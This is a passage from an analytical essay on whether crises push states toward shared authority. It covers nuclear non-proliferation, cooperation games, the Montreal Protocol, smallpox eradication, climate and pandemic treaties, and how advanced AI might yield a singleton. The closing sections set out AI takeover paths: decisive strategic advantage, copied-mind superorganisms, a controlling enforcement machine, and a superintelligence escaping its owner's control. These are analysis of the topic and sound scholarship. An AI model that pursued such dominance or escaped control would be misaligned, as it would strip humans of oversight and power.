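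This was the largest transfer of nuclear authority to date, and it took ten years of negotiation. The Cuban crisis and China's first test in 1964 gave governments more reason to finish the treaty, but they already had its basic design. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and only nine have them today. The difference between those numbers is a poor measure of the treaty's effect, because American protection also persuaded allies such as West Germany and Japan not to build bombs. The treaty has failed to stop determined governments from building them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

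In May 1974 India exposed a gap in the system by exploding a nuclear device whose plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, seven exporting countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year to agree on common conditions for nuclear sales. Their Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members, but its guidelines are not legally binding, and in 2008 it granted India an exemption.

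After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors discovered that it had been enriching uranium in secret, partly at a site they had visited regularly. They had checked only the material that Iraq declared. The Agency's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places and take samples from soil and buildings. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but every state may choose whether to accept it.

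Iraq had no such choice, because the Security Council ordered it to place all its material that could be used in bombs under the Agency's exclusive control. No international body has come closer to holding the powers described in the Acheson-Lilienthal report, but the order applied only to one country, which had just lost a war.

| Shock | Result | Earlier design | Authority handed over | Record since |
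|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 | Failed talks | Bohr's and later American proposals | None | Nine nuclear states |
| Cuban crisis, 1962 | Hotline and partial test ban | Western offer of August 1962 | None | Both still exist |
| Indian test, 1974 | Nuclear Suppliers Group | An exporters' committee formed in 1971 | None; voluntary guidelines | Exempted India in 2008 |
| Iraq's secret programme, 1991 | Additional Protocol | The Agency's existing inspections | Wider access for inspectors | Iran has not ratified it |

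### The end of New START and the treaty review of 2026

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, also limited their own arsenals through a series of treaties that began in 1972. The last was New START, signed in 2010, which allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but promised to respect the limits.

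New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reported that Vladimir Putin had offered to keep its limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, but China refused. China has just over 600 warheads, while Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) gives about 4,000 each for the United States and Russia. Russia wants any wider treaty to cover Britain and France too. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington and Moscow were not holding talks on the subject.

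A treaty among three rivals is harder to design than one between two. Equal limits can reassure two powers, but when there are three, each may worry that the other two will combine against it, and no set of limits can make each power as strong as the other two together.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's five-yearly review, held in New York in April and May 2026, was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome (Kimball, *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, 2026). The United States insisted on mentioning Iran's nuclear programme in the final document, and members could not agree on the wording. When the conference's president then asked them to agree at least on improving the review process, Russia, China and Iran refused, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The treaty remains in force, and its inspections do not depend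 on these conferences. But the quarrel has left its members without an agreed response to Iran's nuclear programme, the subject of the most serious current dispute over the treaty.

On 19 November Trump, Putin and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and declared that nobody could win a nuclear war and nobody should ever start one. They were repeating a 1985 statement by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, which came before treaties that cut both countries' arsenals. This time the leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). They also pledged to uphold state officials' immunity in international courts, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

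### Were the shocks too mild?

One explanation for these modest results is that nothing frightening enough has happened since 1945. The Cuban crisis ended without a nuclear explosion, and most people never knew how close some of its incidents had come to one. If so, a worse shock should lead states to accept more common authority. There is little evidence for this, because Hiroshima was far deadlier than the Cuban crisis and led to no agreement. But Hiroshima was a disaster for a defeated enemy, not for the governments that would have had to give up power. Nobody knows how leaders would behave after a nuclear war that destroyed some of their own cities.

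The commitment problem better explains why governments accepted some rules and refused others. None of the measures they accepted required a nuclear power to trust a rival with its survival. Governments agreed to ban tests they could detect from abroad and to open a hotline, which offered no opportunity to cheat. The suppliers' rules and the wider inspections mainly restricted countries without bombs.

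Limits on large arsenals are also easier to accept than abolition because they can still work if a state cheats a little. Suppose Russia had hidden 50 extra warheads while New START was in force. It would have exceeded its limit by about 3 per cent, and the United States could still have destroyed it in return. If every nuclear state had agreed to give up all its bombs, and only Russia had cheated, 50 hidden bombs would have made it the only nuclear power, with as many as the United States had in 1948. The last step to a world without national nuclear weapons is therefore the most dangerous, and a frightening crisis does not make it safer.

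Ukraine's experience shows the danger of relying on promises that nobody can enforce. After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads on its territory, although Moscow controlled their launch codes. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give them up, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

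Around 1960 the American realists Reinhold Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau concluded that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary, but neither could see how to create one. Governments relied on deterrence instead, which required no trust in a rival's promises. Deterrence has prevented a nuclear war so far, but several decades are too short to show that it always will.

The largest cuts in nuclear weapons came when verification and political relations improved. By 1972 the two superpowers could count each other's missile silos by satellite, so they could limit their missiles without admitting inspectors. Gorbachev later accepted inspections on Soviet soil, which Stalin had ruled out, and signed treaties in 1987 and 1991 that eliminated thousands of weapons. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000. The Chernobyl reactor accident of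 April 1986 may have strengthened Gorbachev's resolve to disarm, but he had already proposed abolishing nuclear weapons that January. Even under these treaties, each government kept command of its own arsenal and was free to withdraw.

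## Can states cooperate against a danger before disaster strikes?

Nuclear disarmament is an unusually hard test of cooperation, because a state that disarms while a rival cheats risks destruction. A state risks much less when it stops making a refrigerant or vaccinates its people against smallpox. Governments have faced several dangers where cooperating carried this lower risk, and have sometimes acted on a scientific warning and sometimes only after a disaster. Their success has depended largely on how much each could gain by leaving the work to others.

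### Two kinds of game

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, a prisoner's dilemma is a situation in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated. Suppose that two countries share a polluted lake. Cleaning up its own sewage would cost each country 10 and improve the lake by an amount worth 6 to each of them. If both clean up, each gains 12 and pays 10, so each is 2 better off. If only one cleans up, it loses 4 and its neighbour gains 6. Whatever its neighbour does, each country is 4 better off doing nothing, so both do nothing and miss the gain of 2.

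Now suppose that the lake recovers only if both countries clean up, and that a healthy lake is worth 12 to each. Each country still gains 2 if both act, but it can no longer benefit from its neighbour's work without acting itself. Each will therefore clean up only if it expects the other to do so, because acting alone would waste 10. This is an assurance game, which many economists call a coordination game.

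Promises are much easier to keep in an assurance game than in a prisoner's dilemma, where a country has a reason to cheat even when it fully trusts the other side. In an assurance game, a country with that trust has no reason to cheat, so public pledges or good monitoring may be enough. A treaty can therefore achieve a lot by turning a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

### Treaties that enforce themselves

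In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett asked what treaties can achieve when no third party can enforce them. Such a treaty lasts only if each member prefers staying to leaving, given how the others would respond. The others' threats must also be believable, because members will be tempted to renegotiate and drop a punishment that would hurt them too.

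This limits membership, as an invented example shows. Each of 200 identical countries can cut its pollution at a cost of 10, and each cut is worth 4 to every country. If only two countries made cuts, each would gain 8 at a cost of 10, so they would not do it. With three, each would gain 12, for a net gain of 2. If one of the three left, the other two would stop cutting and the one that left would lose its net gain, so a treaty among three can last. But a fourth country would have a net gain of 6 if it joined (16 less 10) and 12 if it stayed out. The treaty therefore stays at three members, although a treaty of all 200 would give each country a net gain of 790.

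If each cut were worth only 0.051 to every country, cutting would leave countries better off only if at least 197 of them did it together. Nearly every country would then have a reason to join, but full cooperation would be worth just 0.2 to each. Barrett's later paper, *A Theory of International Co-operation*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. In that model, a self-enforcing treaty cannot hold even three countries together for some problems, and it can hold about 200 together only when the gains from cooperation are small.

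*International environmental agreements reconsidered*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, cites the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty as a success among a few countries. In 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain (for Canada) banned hunting seals at sea, which was wiping out the herds. In return, the countries that owned the breeding islands gave the others a share of the skins.

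In the 200-country example, members can punish a deserter only by polluting more. They have more leverage if they can also offer payments, as the seal treaty did, or withhold something outsiders want, such as trade.

### The forty-euro experiment

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) used real money to test cooperation against a shared danger. They put students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every player paid €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account. If the group paid in a total of at least €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If not, they lost it with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the group.

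A player who contributed a fair share of €20 kept the other €20 for certain if the group reached its target. A player who contributed nothing in a group that missed the target kept either all €40 or nothing, which averaged €4, €20 or €36 depending on the risk of loss.

| Chance of loss | Fair share in a successful group | Paying nothing in a failing group, on average | Groups that reached the target |
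|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10 per cent risk, the groups were right not to pay, because reaching the target would have cost them more than the danger did on average. At 90 per cent, they were playing an assurance game, in which paying made sense only if enough others paid too. If the other five had each paid €20, the sixth player's €20 was worth paying because it decided whether the group succeeded. If the others had paid nothing, paying was a waste because one player could not reach the target alone. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) prove in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* that at every risk below 100 per cent, paying nothing is an equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing course alone. An equilibrium that reaches the target exists only when the risk is at least 50 per cent.

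When the risk of losing their remaining money was 90 per cent, half the groups still failed, even though every player would have gained from success. The failing groups only just missed the target, which left their players worse off than if they had contributed less. In a group that stopped at €114, for example, each player would have paid €19 on average and had only a one-in-ten chance of keeping the other €21.

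Unequal wealth makes it harder to agree on a fair share. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the game at 90 per cent risk and also ran it with starting sums ranging from €20 to €60. Poorer players contributed a larger share of their money than richer ones. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that communication improved results even in culturally mixed groups, though it did not change the behaviour of determined free riders.

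### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Players in Milinski's game knew exactly how much was needed to avert catastrophe. In 2012, Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg found that cooperation collapsed when players were uncertain about the threshold that would trigger it. Uncertainty about the size of the catastrophe did little harm to cooperation.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes how these experiments worked. Players in groups of ten could buy chips that stood for cuts in emissions, up to ten each at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a set threshold, each player lost €15. Eight groups in ten avoided the loss when the threshold was exactly 150 chips, but none did when it could be anywhere from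 100 to 200.

The payoffs explain the difference. If the threshold is 150 and the others have bought 135, a player can save €15 by buying the last 15 chips for €6. But if every number from 100 to 200 is equally likely to be the threshold, one more chip in that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That saves each player €0.15 on average, and the chip's usual return adds €0.05. A €1 chip is therefore worth €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the group, so the players again face a prisoner's dilemma.

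Each chip is worth more to its buyer when the range of possible thresholds is narrower. If the threshold lies between 140 and 160, a €1 chip is worth €0.80, still less than it costs. If the threshold lies between 145 and 155, the chip is worth €1.55. In Barrett and Dannenberg's 2014 follow-up, no group succeeded with the wider range, while four in ten did with the narrower one.

Hurlstone and colleagues repeated the test with 240 people in Australia. They used groups of six and ten rounds, as Milinski had, but players whose group failed always lost 90 per cent of their remaining money. When the target was known to be $120, nine groups in ten reached it. When it could be anything from $0 to $240, only three in ten paid in $120, and the groups' average chance of avoiding the loss was 42 per cent. Uncertainty therefore did less harm than in the one-round game, but still a lot.

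Other groups were warned halfway through that the threshold lay between $108 and $132. Seven in ten then paid in at least $120, although with so few groups the improvement could be due to chance. Only two reached $132, the lowest amount certain to meet the threshold, even though doing so would have cost each player just $2 more than a fair share of $120.

These games are better for comparing conditions than for predicting what governments will do. Students risk a small sum that they could lose within the hour, while ministers spend taxpayers' money to prevent damage that may come after they leave office. Milinski also warned, in an interview with IPS News, that cooperation falls as groups get larger. But a few large countries can make most of the emissions cuts, since China and the United States produce over 40 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide. Governments can also pay one another,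 restrict trade and set up inspections, none of which the players could do. The games may therefore understate how well states can cooperate when they use these tools well.

### Ozone: a treaty before the hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the high-altitude ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but European producers resisted strict limits. In March 1985 twenty governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to do research and share information. They could not agree on limits but decided to keep negotiating.

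Eight weeks later, British scientists reported that the ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third in spring. This "ozone hole" alarmed the public, but its influence on the negotiators is less clear. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, later said that they had left the hole out of the talks because nobody had yet shown that CFCs caused it. Aircraft measurements settled that question only in the weeks around the signing of the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Governments had therefore begun to cooperate before the hole was reported, and agreed on limits before they knew what caused it.

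Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs in just over a decade. It would take effect only after at least 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption had ratified it. This condition gave governments the assurance that players in Milinski's game lacked, because none had to make cuts until most of the big users had committed to them too.

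Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, attributes much of the Montreal Protocol's success to its trade rules, which barred members from trading CFCs, or products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. When few countries had joined, an outsider could still trade with the rest, but once most had joined, it had hardly anyone left to trade with. A government that might have gained by staying out while others joined now had a reason to join if it expected others to, which turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

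The threat of a trade ban was believable because the ban also served the members' own interests. Without it, CFC factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty and sold their products back to members. According to Barrett, the members never had to carry out the threat. They had also planned to restrict goods made with CFCs but not containing them, but experts found this impractical.

The trade ban alone would have been hard on poor countries, which had done little to cause the problem. The Protocol gave them ten extra years to comply. In 1990 its members also set up a fund to cover their costs, and rich countries had paid $2.27 billion into it by July 2007. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after holding out for such help.

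The limits then became much stricter. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and two years later they moved the date to 1996. By 1998 they had revised the Protocol seven times. In 2007 they agreed to phase out HCFCs sooner. These gases destroy less ozone than CFCs and had replaced many of them. Although the Protocol allows majority votes on stricter limits, members have decided by consensus.

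The system has also survived a serious breach. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government closed illegal factories, and emissions fell again within a few years. Scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level around 2066.

This success was due partly to good design and partly to what Barrett calls "unusually favourable" starting conditions. Ozone loss causes skin cancer and harms every country, and substitutes for CFCs were fairly cheap. The companies that made CFCs were also well placed to sell the replacements, so many of them had little reason to fight the treaty.

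### Smallpox across the Cold War divide

In 1958 the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate smallpox worldwide. No new disaster had prompted him. The disease had killed people for centuries, and rich countries had largely eliminated it at home. Governments accepted the goal the next year but paid little for it. In 1966 they approved a special budget of $2.4 million a year by only two votes.

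Donald Henderson, an American doctor, led the campaign against smallpox from 1967, and the Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. Mass vaccination had failed to stop the disease in crowded countries, so health workers began to search for outbreaks and vaccinate the people around each patient. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO's member states declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

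Eradicating smallpox was like cleaning up the lake that recovers only if both countries act. A single country with smallpox could infect the rest, so every country had to keep vaccinating until the last outbreak ended. Rich countries had a strong reason to pay for eradication in poorer ones. In the late 1960s the United States spent about $150 million a year on vaccination and quarantine to protect itself, more than the campaign received in international aid over the whole period from 1967 to 1979.

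The campaign to eradicate smallpox did not require either superpower to trust the other with its security. A government that secretly stopped vaccinating would mainly have hurt its own people. Cooperation was much weaker where secrecy could bring a military advantage. In 1972 the superpowers signed a treaty that banned biological weapons but provided for no inspectors. According to Ken Alibek, a senior Soviet weapons scientist who later defected, the Soviet Union stockpiled smallpox as a weapon while it was helping to eradicate the disease.

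The campaign also transferred almost no authority away from national governments. They ran the vaccination programmes, while WHO advised, trained and coordinated. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still hold the smallpox virus, because governments have repeatedly put off a decision to destroy it.

### Why climate treaties are weaker

Climate scientists also gave an early warning. At a conference in Toronto in 1988, participants called for a 20 per cent cut in global carbon dioxide emissions by 2005, but by 2004 emissions had risen by 32 per cent. The target was global, so no particular country was responsible for meeting it. Barrett adds that all four countries that adopted it as a national goal missed it.

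In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries agreed to cut their emissions by about 5 per cent on average for 2008 to 2012. Barrett argues that a climate treaty must attract nearly all countries, get them to comply, and require deep cuts. Improving one of these often makes another worse. After the United States refused to ratify Kyoto, for example, Canada and Japan made generous credit for their forests a condition of joining. Granting this credit brought more countries into the treaty but reduced what it achieved.

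Kyoto's penalty for missing a target was also weak. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much would have to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But it could refuse to join the next agreement, or demand a generous limit that cancelled the penalty. By 2005 Canada was about 30 percentage points above its target, and in 2011 it announced it would leave the protocol.

Barrett contrasts this with a trade dispute. In 2002 the United States imposed steel tariffs that the World Trade Organization ruled illegal. The European Union prepared to retaliate with tariffs on products such as Florida oranges, less than a year before a presidential election in which Florida would be important. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. Trade rules are easier to enforce because an injured country can punish the offender without hurting everyone else, whereas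 a country that responds to a rival's pollution by polluting more harms the whole world.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country set its own target and imposes no penalty for missing it. Nearly every country joined, but the United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Barrett told Inside Climate News, in *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, that countries want "some kind of assurance that others will contribute", which the agreement does not provide. Similarly, when the threshold was uncertain, players in Hurlstone's laboratory experiment pledged less than they had proposed and then paid less than they had pledged.

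The world could copy Montreal's trade ban, but carbon is much harder to single out in traded goods than CFCs. Almost every product takes energy to make, and two identical steel bars can have very different emissions depending on how the factory got its electricity. A ban on all trade with countries outside the treaty would be simpler, but it would hurt the members so badly that outsiders might not believe the threat. The ban could also start a trade war if outsiders considered the treaty unfair. In 2026, the European Union began with a narrower measure, a charge on the carbon emitted in making certain imports such as steel and cement.

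Barrett recommended separate treaties for different gases and industries, each with its own enforcement. Governments did something close to this in 2016, when they used the Montreal Protocol to limit HFCs, coolants that do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Cheaper solar panels and batteries may help more than any penalty, because a country that saves money by cutting emissions does not need assurance that others will cut theirs.

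### Pandemics: disasters that came first

Shocks are not enough to produce common authority, even in health, one of the areas where we would most expect it. The influenza of 1918 and 1919 produced none, and when governments revised their main treaty on infectious diseases in 1926, they added smallpox and typhus but not influenza.

SARS, a much smaller epidemic, led to more change. This new lung disease spread from southern China in late 2002 and killed nearly 800 people. China at first concealed the extent of the outbreak. The existing international health regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so they did not require China to report it. In 2005 governments adopted new regulations covering any event that might become an international emergency. States must report such events to WHO within 24 hours of assessing them. WHO can also act on information from other sources and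 ask a government to confirm it.

WHO's members had ordered this revision in 1995, after outbreaks of plague in India and Ebola in Central Africa, but progress was slow until SARS gave them a reason to finish it. The regulations bind every member that does not opt out in time, which makes them easier to adopt than an ordinary treaty. But WHO cannot punish a government that fails to report, and its advice on travel and trade is not binding. In early 2020 many countries closed their borders to travellers from China although WHO had advised against it.

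COVID-19 was a far greater shock. European governments, which already shared institutions and a budget, agreed on joint borrowing within months. WHO's members took until December 2021 to start negotiating a pandemic treaty, and they adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. It will be legally binding only on countries that ratify it, and it needs 60 ratifications to take effect. It gives WHO no power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccinations.

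No country can ratify the WHO Pandemic Agreement yet, because governments have not finished its annex on sharing pathogens. Under the planned system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous microbes, and drug companies that used them would provide some of the resulting vaccines and medicines. The annex was due in May 2026, but Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* reported that month that governments needed more time. After another round of talks in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new goal.

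The dispute is another form of the commitment problem. A country with an outbreak must hand over its samples at once, but the vaccines come months later, when every government wants them for its own people. Developing countries therefore want companies to sign enforceable contracts. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that richer countries want users to have anonymous access to the genetic sequences. However, nobody can collect a share of the benefits from an unknown user. Ramakrishnan (2026) reported in October, in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, that governments also still disagreed about which pathogens, laboratories and databases to include.

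Companies fear that contracts will slow research in an emergency. Poorer countries remember 2007, when Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because it could not afford the vaccines that foreign companies made from them. COVID-19 showed why an agreement was necessary, but it also gave governments new reasons to distrust one another, since rich countries bought most of the early vaccine doses. The United States, whose companies and laboratories would be central to any such system, left WHO in January 2026.

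Two experiments also offer a little evidence on whether a disaster makes people more cooperative. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, Szekely, Lipari and colleagues, in *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, ran a version of Milinski's game over 28 days, with new groups of six each day. Vriens and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms*, repeated it after the pandemic had begun. Contributions and success rates were much the same as before. Players in an anonymous game may behave differently from ministers, but the result doesn't support the idea that living through a disaster is enough to make people cooperate.

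### How much authority did success require?

| Danger | What came first | Earlier design | Authority handed over | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | Scientific warning; hole discovered during the talks | Vienna Convention | Binding limits on listed chemicals | CFCs almost gone |
| Smallpox | No new shock | Soviet proposal of 1958 | Almost none | Eradicated by 1980 |
| Climate change | Scientific warnings | Toronto target; Kyoto | Very little | Emissions far above the 1988 level |
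| New diseases, 2005 | SARS | Revision begun in 1995 | Duty to report outbreaks | Weak compliance |
| Pandemics, 2025 | COVID-19 | The 2005 regulations | None yet | Not in force |

Neither of the two clear successes followed a disaster or required anything like a world government. This weakens Bostrom's argument that pressing problems will gradually build support for a singleton, because each problem that governments solve with a treaty or a shared campaign removes a reason to create one.

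The remaining problems are mostly those in which a state can gain by cheating or must give something up long before it gets anything back. A common authority that could enforce its rules would help most with these problems. But a government that benefits from the lack of enforcement has little reason to vote for such an authority, and a disaster will change its position only if it also changes what the government stands to gain.

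## Could advanced AI produce a singleton by conquest, treaty or shock?

States find it hardest to cooperate when one of them could gain a lasting advantage by cheating, and advanced AI may be the extreme case. The first state or company to build a system far more capable than anyone else's might be able to dominate the world. Fear of that outcome could push rivals into a treaty, and so could a serious accident.

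### How a lead could become a singleton

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom examined what might happen if someone built a machine that far exceeded human abilities in almost every intellectual field. He defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let a project dominate the world completely.

Such an advantage could grow from a modest lead. Once AI systems do most AI research, each system helps to build a better one, so progress may speed up sharply. A project that enters this phase a few months before its rivals could be far ahead by the time they reach it. It could then use its systems to invent weapons, break into other countries' computers or disable their armed forces. If it also stopped every later challenger from catching up, it would be a singleton.

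The outcome depends on how long this phase lasts compared with the leader's head start. The Soviet Union launched a satellite less than four months before the United States did, and the American atomic bomb came four years before the Soviet one. A four-month lead would be more than enough for the leader to prevail if the phase took a week, but if it took twenty years, even a four-year lead would probably leave several powers in the race. Bostrom thought a transition lasting months or years could end with either one dominant power or several competing ones.

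Rivals can shrink a lead by stealing designs, hiring away staff or copying published work. In spring 2026 the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that China is probably "many years behind" in making AI chips, though he was defending his government's export controls at the time.

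The leader might also choose not to use its advantage. Bostrom observes that the United States did not turn its nuclear monopoly into a world order. The monopoly was too weak for the United States to conquer the Soviet Union, so this restraint is weak evidence of how a government would behave if it were sure of winning. Bostrom suggests that governments may hold back because they doubt their advantage is decisive, because they dislike enormous gambles, or because their own officials refuse to take part. A machine pursuing its own goal might have none of these inhibitions.

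Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that AI would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it improved military power very suddenly and also undermined nuclear deterrence. If the improvement were gradual, other states could build their own systems or attack the leading state's project before its advantage became decisive. Undermining deterrence would be hard, since a single undetected missile submarine could destroy dozens of cities.

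### A singleton that forms later

If no project wins the first race, several powers will have advanced AI at the same time. In the book's eleventh chapter, Bostrom considers three ways a singleton could still form.

A second transition could produce a singleton even if the first did not. Suppose the first advanced minds are uploads, human minds running on computers, and several countries have them. The uploads might later design a much more capable artificial mind. Because uploads could think and work far faster than people, a head start of a few weeks might contain as much research as several years do now. The country that made this second breakthrough first could gain the decisive advantage that no country gained from uploads.

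A singleton could also grow out of what Bostrom, following the researcher Carl Shulman, calls superorganisms. These are large groups of copied minds that share a goal and care more about the group than about their own survival. Human organisations become harder to run as they grow, because managers have to watch employees whose interests differ from theirs. A firm staffed by copies of one trusted worker would need much less of this supervision, and a state with an army of such copies would have little reason to fear a mutiny. Organisations could then grow much larger than they do today, perhaps large enough to absorb all the others. But if every great power had such an army, each could still resist the others.

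The powers might also unite by treaty. A common authority could end arms races and limit the copying of digital minds before there were more of them than available resources could support. Bostrom sees enforcement as a major obstacle, because a party could violate the treaty in secret, and one member might take control of an agency strong enough to stop violations.

Advanced AI could help with the first difficulty if the parties could inspect one another's machines and verify the machines' goals. But a machine that passed inspection might already have built another that nobody had inspected. The parties could instead build the kind of joint enforcement machine that Assadi discusses and make it more powerful than any party. They would need to guard against hidden sabotage and know how to control the machine. If the plan worked, the machine would be the singleton's highest authority.

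### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also come to dominate without attacking anyone, by growing much faster than the others. Assadi compares this with the rise of Britain. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Britain's share of world output, not counting its colonies, grew from about 1 per cent in 1500 to about 9 per cent in 1870. That was enough to support the largest empire in history, but Britain still faced other great powers.

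*Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025), by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, mainly argues that AI could make a country's economy grow faster as it gets larger. If AI and robots can do most work, a country can invest its output in more of them, and they can then produce still more and improve the technology.

A head start matters more if growth accelerates. Suppose two countries have economies of equal size, and one starts to automate a year before the other. If each economy doubles every year once it starts to automate, the leader will stay twice as large as the follower. But suppose instead that the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Less than two years after it started, the leader has doubled five times and is 32 times its original size. The follower started less than a year ago and has not finished its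 first doubling.

Growth of this kind cannot continue for long, because output in the example would become infinite at the end of the second year. Shortages of energy, materials or land would slow the leader, and the follower could then catch up. The leader would therefore have to turn its lead into lasting control, for example by claiming resources in space or building defences that made its rivals' nuclear weapons useless.

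Other countries could slow the leader by refusing to sell it what it needs. The United States still buys critical minerals from China, which had suspended a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony. The suspension was due to expire in late November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. But a boycott would require the other countries to cooperate, and each could profit by selling to the leader while the rest refused.

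### Should rivals deter a bid for dominance?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) argued that if one state tried to gain control of the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could start with spying, then move to covert interference with the training of a model, cyberattacks on power supplies and cooling systems, and finally missile strikes on data centres. Because each great power can already do much of this, each should expect its own bid to fail. The three call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They want governments to make it more stable by stating clearly what would provoke an attack and by building data centres far from cities.

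One weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that a state retaliates for a nuclear attack after an unmistakable event, whereas it would have to strike an AI project before the dangerous system existed, based on a guess about how close the other side was. Satellites can detect a data centre, but not a research team's discovery of a way to do the same work with a tenth of the computing power. A government might therefore attack too late, or attack a project that was never a threat. A bid for dominance through slow economic growth would be even harder to deter, because it would have no clear start.

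Katzke and Futerman also expect rivals to interfere, but they see this as a reason not to race. Those who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both assumptions are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival. They might attack it even at some risk of nuclear war, hoping that a limited strike would lead only to a limited response. The United States could avoid this danger in only three ways. Its rivals might not grasp what superintelligence meant, but the argument for racing assumes that they do. It might keep the project secret, but that is probably impossible for a project of such size. Or its rivals might think they could win the race, in which case an American victory is far from certain.

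They add two dangers that would remain even if no war broke out. A machine able to defeat the armed forces of great powers could also defeat its owner if it escaped control, and a race would leave less time to learn how to control it. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it is "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence vastly more capable than they are, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. If the owner did keep control, the few people in charge of the machine would have enormous power over their own country, which could end its democracy.

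The two arguments differ mainly on whether sabotage would stay limited. If it would, the threat of sabotage might hold the great powers back for years, much as nuclear deterrence has. If it could easily lead to a wider war, governments need an agreement before anyone comes close to success. There is little historical evidence to go on, because no nuclear power has bombed another's most important research programme.

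Katzke and Futerman think an agreement is feasible because a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI and would not be part of the wider economy, which would make it easier to ban and monitor. This is doubtful, because the companies that build the most advanced systems also sell AI to millions of customers and use similar chips and data centres for both. Inspectors would face much the same difficulty with AI as with nuclear energy. The Acheson-Lilienthal report concluded that inspection alone could not separate peaceful nuclear work from work on a bomb.

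### When would a pause serve a state's own interest?

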